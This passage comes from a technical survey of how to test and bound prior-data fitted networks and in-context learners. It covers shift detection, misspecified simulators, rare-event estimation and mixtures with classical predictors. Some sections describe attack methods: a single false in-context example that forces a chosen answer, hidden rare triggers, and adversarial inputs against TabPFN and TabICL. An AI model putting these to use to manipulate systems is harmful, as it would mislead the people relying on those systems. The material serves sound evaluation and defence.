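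Developers can try to include such changes in the prior. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) introduced a version of TabPFN trained on tables whose causal graphs change over time. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 14 shifted datasets and found that it reduced accuracy on the shifted rows by 1.4 points on average. Three of the datasets on which it reduced accuracy consist of image features, so the test included many changes its prior was not designed for.

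### An alarm that needs no labels

Nguyen and colleagues also developed an alarm for harmful shifts. It uses a small set of familiar rows with known labels, called the anchor, and works as follows:

1. Take a batch of new rows and record the network's predictions for them.
2. Briefly retrain the network's final layers to contradict those predictions while still predicting the anchor's labels correctly.
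3. Measure the loss on the anchor. If the new rows are familiar, the two goals conflict and the loss stays high. If the rows are very different, the goals interfere less and the loss is lower.
4. Raise the alarm if the loss is lower than in about 95 per cent of trial runs with familiar batches.

With 50 trial runs, the probability of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is at most 5 per cent plus 1/51, or about 7 per cent. This guarantee requires fixed settings, so it doesn't apply to the main experiment, where the researchers chose the learning rate using known shifted data.

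The table shows some of the results. Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Batches with an alarm, TabPFN | Batches with an alarm, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 (medical images) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
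| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

With TabICL, the alarm detected at least 99 per cent of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts. But it also went off on almost every Bank Marketing batch, where accuracy fell by less than the threshold. This doesn't violate the bound on false alarms, which covers only batches with no shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no alarm of this kind can separate harmful from harmless shifts perfectly, because harm depends on whether the new rows fall where the network makes mistakes. They also prove that the alarm detects sufficiently extreme shifts, but the theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

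The alarm also can't detect a change in the labels alone. If the same kinds of borrowers apply for loans but more of them default, the new rows resemble the earlier ones even though the predictions are wrong.

### Is the prior or the network at fault?

Earlier sections split a network's regret into a part due to the prior and a part due to imperfect imitation of the exact mixture. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, derive a more detailed version for tabular networks. Compared with a predictor that knows the true source of each table, the network's excess loss is

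coverage + λ · (η + context + transport) + (1 − λ) · off-support.

Here λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can produce, and η is the approximation gap. The other terms are:

- **Coverage** is the cost of replacing each real task with the closest one that the prior can produce.
- **Context** is the loss that even the exact mixture incurs because it has only a limited number of labelled rows.
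- **Transport** is positive if real use involves more of the tasks on which the network does badly, and negative if it involves fewer.
- **Off-support** is the network's additional loss on tasks outside the prior. It can be negative, since networks sometimes generalise beyond their prior.

A benchmark score combines all of these terms. Nobody has yet measured the coverage, transport and off-support terms for a tabular network on real data.

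The approximation gap can be measured for a simpler prior. Hülskamp and colleagues kept the realistic features of TabICL's training tables but generated the labels with a small random neural network, which let them approximate the exact mixture with a slow sampling method. A network trained on this prior came very close to that approximation. The remaining gap depended on how often tables of each size appeared in training. It was visible on small tables when training drew sizes evenly, and on large tables when training favoured small ones. This fits the earlier theorems, which allow large errors on cases that are rare in training.

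For the priors that developers actually use, the best possible predictions are unknown, so a network's predictions can't be compared with them. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks on separate samples from the same prior and measured how often their predictions differed. Increasing the training data beyond about 10,000 tables reduced the disagreement between small TabICL networks on real datasets only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent. All the networks had the same target, so the remaining disagreement means that at least some of them did not match it exactly.

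Averaging the networks' forecasts removes some of this error. The log loss of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the networks' log losses. In tests with eight full-size networks, the average forecast did better than the average single network on all 51 TabArena datasets.

However, the networks can agree and still be wrong, because disagreement can only reveal differences between them, not an error they share through the prior. For example, eight perfect copies of the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins would make identical predictions for every toss of a fair coin, and all of them would predict it badly.

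*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way the prior itself can cause bad predictions. Common priors make the features and the rule for the labels depend on each other, so the features provide evidence about the rule. Suppose that in training, widely spread features always come with falling labels, and closely packed features with rising ones. A real table with widely spread features and rising labels matches neither pattern. If it has many feature columns and few labelled rows, the exact mixture may give most of its weight to the pattern that fits the features and predict the labels badly.

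### Networks trained on a simulator

Scientists use a similar method, called neural posterior estimation, to estimate quantities they cannot measure directly. They draw parameters from a prior, run a simulator with them, and train a network to recover the parameters from the output. Each setting of the parameters corresponds to a task. The network gives a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single estimate. After training, it can analyse new observations without further simulations.

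A simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the real process. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that exact Bayesian methods then settle on the parameters whose simulated distribution is closest to the real one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A trained network may not find those parameters.

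Suppose a simulator produces 100 normally distributed measurements with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, while the real measurements have a variance of 4. With a flat prior, the exact method gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.196 on either side of the average. For the real measurements, that interval contains the true mean only about 67 per cent of the time. It is centred correctly but too narrow, and better training would not help because the error comes from the simulator.

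Suppose a network receives the average and variance of the measurements. In training, the measured variance is nearly always within about 0.3 of 1. A variance of 4 is about 21 standard deviations above 1, so the training loss effectively does not constrain the network's answer there. According to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), this kind of extrapolation often produces overconfident or misleading results. Even a moderate mismatch can harm both the estimates and their stated uncertainty, according to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026).

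*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) tested networks that estimate properties of the universe from the positions of galaxies. The networks were trained on one simulator and tested on data from other versions. Their estimates of σ₈, which describes how strongly matter clumps together, were biased, while the other parameters showed no serious problem in this test. The true values were known because the test data were also simulated, but they are not known for the real universe, so estimates from real data can't be checked in this way.

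### Detecting and correcting a wrong simulator

The galaxy researchers also compared the answers of several networks, which varied considerably, including for parameters other than σ₈. They took this as further evidence of misspecification. As with tables, this check can't reveal an error that all the networks share.

Another approach adds adjustable corrections to the simulator's output, each with a prior centred on zero. If the data push a correction far from zero, this signals a mismatch and shows which feature of the data the simulator fails to reproduce. In the example above, the correction would appear in the variance.

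Some mismatches between a simulator and reality can't be detected from the observations. If a real instrument reads 0.5 too high and the simulator doesn't include this fault, the measurements look like simulated ones with a higher mean. The network can give the correct answer for the simulator and still be wrong by 0.5. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) warns that wrong simulators can produce data that look familiar in this way.

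Measurements with known true parameters can expose such a fault. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses them to correct a network trained on simulations. In one wind-tunnel experiment, the simulator was right but the prior for its parameter was wrong. RoPE, a rival correction method, did not improve when given more of these measurements. A method that corrects one kind of mismatch may therefore fail on another.

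Many corrections also need real observations during training or extra computation for each new dataset, so scientists lose the advantage of training one network and reusing it. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) instead changes the quantity being estimated. Its method gives valid confidence sets for the parameters that bring the simulator as close as possible to the real process, even when the simulator is wrong, although those parameters may still describe the process badly.

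### Do language models follow Bayesian rules?

For language models, researchers know neither the prior nor the exact mixture, but they can test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Suppose a prompt contains 50 tosses of a coin, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. The model then generates 25 more tosses and forecasts the one after that. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so if the model is a Bayesian predictor that assumes the coin's bias is fixed, its later forecasts must also average 0.6 over many repetitions. This requirement is called the martingale property.

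Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for coins of bias 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. Most models also failed on normally distributed numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task about symptoms and disease.

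The models' uncertainty about a coin shrank as the prompt grew, but it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model were closer to that rate.

Long runs are a harsh test of any approximation because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error per step has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one error over 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore give more weight to the short runs. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 in the coin experiments. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

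A failure also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that in-context learning is not Bayesian. PTW is an exact Bayesian mixture, but it would fail this test. After 50 heads, it assigns a high probability to another head on the next toss but a lower one to a head 100 tosses later, because the coin may have changed by then. A language model could likewise have learned from its training text that patterns often change. Failure is evidence against Bayesian prediction that assumes a fixed source, which is what a user wants when the order of the data has no meaning. For instance, a model that fills in missing patients in a medical trial should not give a different result because it started with patient 100 instead of patient 51.

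Later work suggests that transformers can have this kind of consistency when their training data require it. For example, the transformer that Aswadi and colleagues trained on fixed coins generated long runs of tosses that closely matched the exact Bayesian distribution. Other researchers have applied the same idea to tabular networks to separate irreducible noise from uncertainty that more labelled rows would remove. Hülskamp and colleagues point out that because these methods take the trained network as given, they can't detect uncertainty about whether training produced the right predictor.

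## What a generalisation test can and cannot establish

Much of the evidence in earlier sections comes from tests of a few thousand sequences. Such a test supports a precise claim about new sequences from the same source, but it provides much less evidence about other sources or the worst possible sequence.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 sequences from the training prior and counts a regret of more than 20 bits against the exact mixture as a failure. The network never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 sequences from that prior. For n sequences, the exact limit is

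1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) sets out the conditions for this limit. The tester must choose n before seeing any results, and the test cases must be independent, which they may not be if several texts have the same author. The 95 per cent is how often the method gives a correct limit over many tests, not the probability that this particular network is safe.

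Selecting a network by its test result also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose 20 networks each fail on 3 in 10,000 sequences. Each has a 5 per cent chance of completing the test with no failures, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. A developer who reports only that network's test will give a limit that is too low far more than 5 per cent of the time.

Many published safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts. The model would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a common benchmark, 59 per cent of the time. A clean result on AdvBench shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57 per cent. The largest test in the review had 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on it could lower that limit to 0.14 per cent.

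### Sequences from other sources

A tester can use the limit of 3 in 10,000 to draw conclusions about another distribution only if they know how the two are related. If no sequence is more than C times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the new failure rate is at most C times the old limit. For C = 100 that is 3 per cent, and above about C = 3,300 the limit exceeds 100 per cent.

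A test with no failures also gives very little evidence about how a network behaves across all 2²⁵⁶ binary sequences of length 256, because the training prior may almost never produce most of them. For instance, coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 hardly ever produce the roughly balanced sequences that make up about 96 per cent of the total. A network trained on those coins could therefore fail on every roughly balanced sequence and still pass a test of 10,000 sequences drawn from the same coins.

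### Failures with a rare trigger

Random tests can also miss failures within the training distribution. In the rare-prefix construction of Li and Teng, a predictor fails only after one particular beginning. If that beginning has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, the chance that it never appears in 10,000 sequences is

(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

The test misses the failure about 99 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would require about 3.1 million sequences. A system that handles a million such sequences a day would fail about once a day. An adversary who knew the trigger could cause the failure at will.

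*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how language models respond when their tools occasionally fail. At the three lowest failure rates, the researchers ran 90 sets of up to 50 trials, and no tool failed in any of them. The results looked as if the models had stopped reacting to failures, but there had been no failures to react to.

If the tester knows which failure to look for, splitting the failure's probability into stages can make it much easier to measure. Suppose one particular sequence of 20 fair bits triggers the failure. The tester can estimate how often the first bit matches, then start from matching sequences to estimate how often the second bit does, and so on. With 1,000 samples per stage, the product of the estimates has a typical error of about 14 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 52 million sequences for the same accuracy.

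*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses stages of this kind to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ that a chosen token becomes a model's top prediction. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses signals from inside the model to shift samples towards sequence beginnings that seem likely to lead to the failure. Both methods need a description of the failure and a score that rises as a sequence approaches it, so they would not reveal an unknown codeword if nothing changed until its last bit.

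A more ambitious idea is to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without sampling. This could in principle account for events that no test has produced. But according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the current method has good guarantees only for untrained networks.

### Why averages of log loss are fragile

Rare failures matter more for log loss because it has no upper bound. A network that guesses after the 20-bit trigger barely changes its average loss. If it instead gave the correct symbol a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at each of the remaining 236 steps of a 256-symbol sequence, it would lose 236,000 bits on that sequence, and its true average loss would rise by 0.23 bits per sequence. A test of 10,000 sequences would still have a 99 per cent chance of never including the trigger. The standard error would not reveal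 the failure either, because the tester calculates it from the same sequences.

A floor on the probabilities restores a ceiling. For binary symbols, the developer can replace each forecast ρ with

(1 − ε)ρ + ε/2.

With ε = 0.001, no symbol has a probability below 0.0005, so the loss is at most about 11 bits per symbol, or 2,807 bits over 256 symbols. Using this ε adds at most 0.37 bits to the loss over the whole sequence.

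The clean test then also supports a claim about the average loss. Suppose none of the 10,000 sequences had a loss above a threshold the developer set in advance. Then, at 95 per cent confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 sequences exceed that threshold, and each loses at most 2,807 bits. Together they add at most 0.84 bits to the true average, whereas without the floor their contribution would have no limit.

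Some predictors have a built-in floor on the probabilities they assign. The KT estimator starts with half a head and half a tail in its counts, so even after 255 heads it gives tails a probability of 1/512 and loses at most 9 bits on the next toss. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found that transformers can learn a similar floor. They trained small transformers on sources with five symbols, where the next symbol depends on the last two. When each sequence began with a fixed marker, the networks used it to add a constant to their counts. With a constant of 1, if a pair of symbols has appeared three times, a symbol that has never followed it gets a probability of 1/8 instead of zero. But a learned floor is weaker than a built-in one because it might disappear on unfamiliar sequences.

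### Which shifts to test

The result of a test outside the training distribution depends heavily on which change the tester chooses. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, under eight changes to the data. The table gives average scores for some of these changes on 49 classification datasets, with 10 random seeds each (higher is better).

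| Condition | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.854 | 0.828 |
| Noise padding | 0.845 | 0.821 |
| Hub poisoning | 0.828 | 0.782 |
| Rank transformation | 0.756 | 0.737 |

A tester would call TabPFN robust after trying only noise padding, but fragile after trying only the rank transformation. TabPFN's score fell by 0.098 under the rank transformation and XGBoost's fell by 0.091, so most of the drop is not specific to TabPFN.

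Networks that write programs show an even sharper contrast, although they are not in-context learners. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), networks trained on a limited range of program behaviours did equally well on new behaviours when the syntax was familiar, but much worse when it was not.

Adding more sequences from the same eight shifts would not help much with a claim about a ninth, because the sample size for that claim is the number of shifts. Even if a tester drew eight shifts at random from all those that matter and the network passed every one, it could still fail on up to 31 per cent of the rest, at 95 per cent confidence. In practice, testers choose the shifts they think of instead of drawing them at random, so the calculation does not strictly apply.

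### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can differ because training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. If the training data allow several solutions, the seed may determine which one a network learns, a problem known as underspecification.

Networks that solve the same task may differ in ways that appear only on unfamiliar data. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that identically configured networks solved the same tasks in qualitatively different ways, and that inputs from outside the training distribution exposed further differences. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) pushed networks away from the usual solutions. Some of the alternatives did better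 under difficult unfamiliar conditions, so the solution that training normally finds is not always the most robust.

Length generalisation can vary in the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many transformers on addition with different seeds and tested them on longer problems. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, one good and one poor. An average can mislead in such cases, because if half of the networks score 95 per cent and the other half 5 per cent, the average is 50 per cent even though no network scores near that.

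*PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of small language models and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of the same sizes and found that individual abilities could appear suddenly and at random during training. The two results are compatible because a model's general progress can be steady while the timing of a particular ability varies.

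A test of one checkpoint may reveal little about a later checkpoint of the same run if the network has changed how it predicts in between. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), networks trained on Markov chains almost always resembled one of four simple predictors, two that memorised the training chains and two that generalised. Which predictor a network resembled depended on the number of training chains and the length of training.

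A developer who will use one particular network can test that network. A claim about an architecture or training method needs many training runs. If ten runs all pass, up to 26 per cent of future runs could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence. If only three runs are tested and all pass, up to 63 per cent could fail. Genewein and colleagues used ten runs in their 2023 length tests, while Grau-Moya and colleagues used three.

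### Searching for the worst input

A tester can search for inputs that cause large errors instead of sampling at random. If the search finds a sequence with a regret of 300 bits, the worst-case regret is at least 300 bits. A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound, because a better search might still succeed, unless it covered every input. A computer can check all of the roughly one million binary sequences of length 20 and find the true maximum for that length, but it cannot check every sequence of length 256.

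The search must also target the right quantity, because a sequence with high loss can have low regret. The adversary in Leshem's proof causes a high loss by always picking the symbol that the predictor considers less likely. Against the KT estimator, this strategy produces equal numbers of heads and tails, where regret is lowest. Regret is highest when all the tosses are heads, although the loss there is very small.

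In-context learners give an attacker an extra opportunity, because the examples in the prompt act as training data. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proved that adding one false example can force a simplified transformer to give any answer the attacker wants. Ignoring learned constants, the network's answer to a query q is

(1/n) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q),

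where n is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are their inputs and outputs, and xᵢ · q is large when the input resembles the query. A false example with input q and output y adds y · |q|²/n to the answer, so the attacker only has to choose y. Least squares has a similar weakness. The network's vulnerability therefore comes from the method it learned, and a more accurate copy of that method would not remove it.

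Searches have also found weaknesses in practical systems. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) attacked TabPFN and TabICL by altering the rows they had to classify. It also tested a defence that gradually replaces the labelled rows in the context with altered ones and leaves the weights unchanged. The defence improved robustness on several benchmarks. This is evidence that it works against the attacks in the study, but a new attack could still defeat it.

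### Does equal behaviour mean an equal algorithm?

If a network used the same algorithm as an exact predictor, the proofs for that predictor would apply to the network too. Equal loss is not enough to show that the algorithms are the same, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge, so researchers have compared what happens inside the two systems.

Mikulik and colleagues did this in 2020 for LSTMs trained on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot machines. An exact coin predictor needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. The LSTM's memory in the prediction tasks consists of 64 numbers with no obvious meaning. The comparison had four steps:

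1. Give both systems the same 500 sequences of 20 steps and record their internal states.
2. Compress the LSTM's states to as many dimensions as the exact predictor's states have, which is two to four.
3. Train a small neural network to translate the LSTM's states into the exact predictor's, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
4. On 500 new sequences, measure how closely the translated states match the real ones. Then put each translated state into the other system and check whether the output stays the same.

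Translating from the LSTM to the exact predictor worked very well for both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the exact predictor has one state for both. If the LSTM has a separate state for each, no translation from the exact predictor's state can recover which one the LSTM was in. After 20 tosses, there are 21 possible counts but over a million possible histories.

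This extra memory is harmless if the LSTM gives the same forecast in both states, but the training data may not ensure this for unusual histories. The study compared the systems mainly on 20-step sequences like those in training, so it could not establish whether the forecasts match on other data. Mikulik and colleagues say the main obstacle to using the method on more complex systems is that it is difficult to cover enough possible experiences.

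On the slot-machine tasks, the states of untrained networks could often be matched to the exact ones about as well as those of trained networks. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history a different state, and a flexible translator can work out the counts from that. Matching states therefore proves little unless the outputs also match.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible translation can match a network to any algorithm, and shows in experiments that this works even for networks that fail at the task. A match found with a simpler translation is more informative because less of it can come from the translation itself.

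Some newer studies therefore allow only linear translations. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text with a hidden variable that moved between eight states. A linear formula applied to the model's internal values recovered an ideal observer's probabilities for the eight states, with some noise. The match was poor for one control model, although its internal values could still be used to guess the current state better than chance. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes similar linear patterns in recurrent networks and transformers.

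Training can also bring a network's states closer to the exact predictor's. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated the state comparison on networks that learn to choose actions. Adding a part that predicts future observations improved the match on a slot-machine task. The networks without this part had already learned nearly optimal actions, which again shows that good behaviour does not require the exact predictor's states.

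D'Angelo and colleagues went beyond states and worked out a possible mechanism in advance. In their theory, the first attention layer copies the last two symbols before each position. The second compares the latest pair with every earlier pair and predicts the symbols that followed, giving more weight to closer matches. Trained transformers had the predicted attention patterns, and a version with only two adjustable numbers matched the fully trained ones on one family of sources.

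The mechanism is stronger evidence than a translation between states because it gives a forecast for every sequence, including untested ones. But the experiments used small networks and data from the training priors. A standard transformer has other components that might matter more on unfamiliar data.

An easier approach is to test the model on inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different outputs. The study *In-Context Occam's Razor* gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits". On new inputs where the two rules gave different answers, the model followed the simpler rule.

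For regression, a change of scale is a useful test. If every output in a noiseless linear problem is multiplied by ten, the least-squares prediction is too, and it remains exact. In *SSA* (2025), the error of transformers trained on linear functions rose sharply when the coefficients became larger than in training. Some of that rise would occur even if the relative error stayed the same, but exact least squares would have no error. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures under changed prompts as evidence that such networks have not learned least squares. Their agreement with least squares on familiar data did not establish which algorithm they used.

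### What to report

Many results are published without the information needed to interpret them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero rates. One rate came from repeated attempts at a single task, another was a share of tasks that were each attempted 30 times, and a third came from tests that allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. These rates cannot be compared directly, and a rate of "0%" reported without a sample size sets no upper limit on the true rate.

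Testing predictors on the same sequences also makes the comparison much more precise. For 256 tosses of a coin with bias 0.2, chance makes the loss vary by about 13 bits from one sequence to the next. If Feder and Urbanke had tested their two-coin transformer and the exact mixture on separate sets of 4,096 sequences, the standard error of the difference in loss would have been about 0.28 bits. They used the same sequences for both and subtracted the losses sequence by sequence, which reduced the standard error to 0.0013 bits.

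A sound report of a generalisation test should state:

- where the test sequences came from, how long they were, and whether the tester fixed their number in advance
- what counted as a failure, how many there were, and the upper limit on the failure rate
- the average loss, the largest loss on any single sequence, and any floor on the probabilities
- the loss of an exact or rival predictor on the same sequences, with the standard error of the difference
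- every shift that the tester tried, and the reason for choosing it
- the result of every training run, and how the tester chose the network if only one was tested
- the method and computing budget of any search for bad inputs, with the worst input it found
- for any claim about the network's algorithm, how flexible the translation was and how well it worked on an untrained network.

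## Combining a trained network with an algorithm that has a bound

A developer can give a trained network a worst-case bound, which testing cannot establish, by running a classical algorithm alongside it and averaging the probabilities the two assign to a whole sequence. The network doesn't need retraining, and the averaging adds at most 1 bit to its total log loss on the sequence.

### An equal mixture

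Let ρ(x) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence x, and PTW(x) the probability from partition tree weighting. The combined predictor is

m(x) = ½ ρ(x) + ½ PTW(x).

By the mixture inequality, m(x) is at least half of ρ(x) and at least half of PTW(x). Halving a probability adds 1 bit of loss, and therefore

loss of m ≤ the smaller of the two losses + 1 bit.

*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) points out this special case. A compression program could get the same result by compressing a file both ways, keeping the shorter version and adding one bit to record the choice, but the mixture doesn't need to see the whole sequence first.

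The proof assumes only that the network's probabilities add up to 1, so the result holds for every sequence, including those longer than the training sequences and those an adversary picks. For a coin that changes after symbol 100 of 256, the bound is 34.5 bits for PTW, 35.5 bits for the mixture, and 380 million bits for a network that only imitates PTW.

The mixture also keeps nearly all of the network's advantage over PTW. If the network loses 30 bits less than PTW on a sequence, the mixture loses at least 29 bits less. A developer who trusts the network more can give it 99 per cent of the initial weight. The mixture then loses at most 0.015 bits more than the network and at most 6.6 bits more than PTW.

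For example, suppose the bias of a coin changes from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 of 256 tosses. A network trained on those two coins approximates their exact mixture, which has an average regret of about 144 bits. Combining the mixture with PTW limits the regret to at most 13 bits.

### When the network fails midway

After each symbol, the combined predictor updates its weights by Bayes' rule. Milan, Veness and colleagues, in *The Forget-me-not Process* (2016), give the general formula, which for two predictors with equal initial weights makes the network's weight

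ρ(x) / (ρ(x) + PTW(x)),

where x is the sequence so far. Each bit by which the network's total loss falls below PTW's doubles the odds in the network's favour.

A predictor's lead is the number of bits by which its total loss is below PTW's. Suppose the network's lead grows steadily to 40 bits over the first 128 symbols. This is realistic for data with a pattern that PTW cannot represent. On 010101…, for example, a network that knows the pattern gains about 1 bit per symbol. After those 128 symbols, the data change, and the network's lead falls by 1 bit per symbol. The table compares the fixed mixture with a version that can switch between predictors.

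| Symbols so far | Network's lead | Network's weight, fixed mixture | Fixed mixture's lead | Network's weight, switching version | Switching version's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 40 | almost 100% | 39 | 98% | 38 |
| 138 | 30 | almost 100% | 29 | 5% | 33 |
| 168 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1% | 33 |
| 256 | −88 | almost 0% | −1 | 1% | 32 |

The fixed mixture follows the failing network for about 40 symbols, until the network's lead over PTW is gone. The mixture still meets its guarantee, finishing only 1 bit behind PTW. But a predictor that used the network for the first half and PTW for the second would have finished 40 bits ahead of PTW.

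The same delay occurs on real text. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) predicted the characters of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two simple models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters and built a lead of about 40,000 bits. The two-character model then did better, but a Bayesian mixture did not start to follow it until about character 310,000. A version that could switch between models followed it almost immediately.

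### Switching between predictors

The switching version averages over plans such as "use the network for 128 symbols, then PTW". The number of plans grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the computation needs only two weights. After each symbol, it does the following:

1. Update both weights by Bayes' rule.
2. Move a small share, α, of each predictor's weight to the other.

The second step stops either weight from getting close to zero, so a predictor that starts to do better can regain weight quickly. In the table, α is 1/256, and PTW has most of the weight after six bad symbols. With α = 0, the method reduces to the fixed mixture, as *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes for the Fixed Share algorithm of Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth.

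For a plan with s switches in n symbols, the loss exceeds the plan's own loss by at most

1 + s · log₂(1/α) + (n − 1 − s) · log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits.

With n = 256 and α = 1/256, this is 2.4 bits for no switch and 10.4 bits for one. Switching therefore helps only if the fixed mixture's delay would add more loss than that.

This choice of α requires knowing the approximate length of the sequence. Veness and colleagues instead proved a bound in 2011 for a share of 1/t at symbol t. For two predictors and s switches in n symbols, the extra loss is at most (s + 1)(1 + log₂ n) bits. With no switches, that is 9 bits for 256 symbols and 21 bits for a million. With one switch, it is 18 and 42 bits. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) gives a bound that depends on when the last switch happened, so the bound stops growing if there are no further switches.

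PTW can also handle the switching itself. Veness and colleagues (2012) applied it to a mixture of predictors that each use only a limited number of recent symbols, as a transformer with a fixed context window does. A switch exactly halfway through 256 symbols then adds at most 5 bits to the log loss, while one after symbol 100 adds up to 20.

### Where the added bound is weak

The developer has to run the classical algorithm as well as the network, but PTW takes little compute. More seriously, a bound relative to PTW is of little use if PTW itself predicts badly. For example, PTW relearns a task from scratch whenever the task returns. The Forget-me-not Process reduces this weakness by storing models of earlier segments for reuse, and its loss exceeds PTW's by at most 1 bit per segment.

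Even good classical methods compress text much less than large networks do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, compressed text in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the size of the networks.

| Method | Wikipedia | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 49.1% | 36.7% |
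| Transformer with 200,000 parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 31.6% | 65.7% |
| The same transformer combined with token counts | 31.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.2% | 5.6% |

A fallback is valuable for the small transformer on code, which is unfamiliar data for it. Keeping the shorter of its output and gzip's for each piece would reduce the average on code from 65.7 per cent to no more than about 36.7 per cent. For Llama 3, the same fallback guarantees only that the compressed code is not much larger than gzip's output, which is over six times the size of Llama 3's own. Slower conventional programs come closer to Llama 3 than gzip does. *StateSMix* (2026) lists PAQ8px at about 1.27 bits per byte on a Wikipedia file, or 16 per cent of the original size, which is still about twice Llama 3's figure.

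Zhang and colleagues combined predictors differently, by multiplying their probabilities instead of averaging them. With q for the forecast from token counts, the combined forecast is proportional to

q^α · ρ^(1−α).

With the best α, the expected loss is provably no higher than the better predictor's, partly because α = 0 and α = 1 give back the two original predictors. A user has to estimate the best α, but on code a single sample of 2,048 bytes was enough to come close to it. The result is also an average over one data distribution, and if the data later change, the method has no guarantee comparable to the 1-bit bound.

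The small added loss from combining predictors also depends on using log loss. If loss is instead the number of wrong guesses, a standard method that chooses randomly between two predictors, with odds based on their past performance, can make up to √(n ln 2 / 2) more mistakes on average over n guesses than the better predictor. For 256 guesses, that is about nine extra mistakes.

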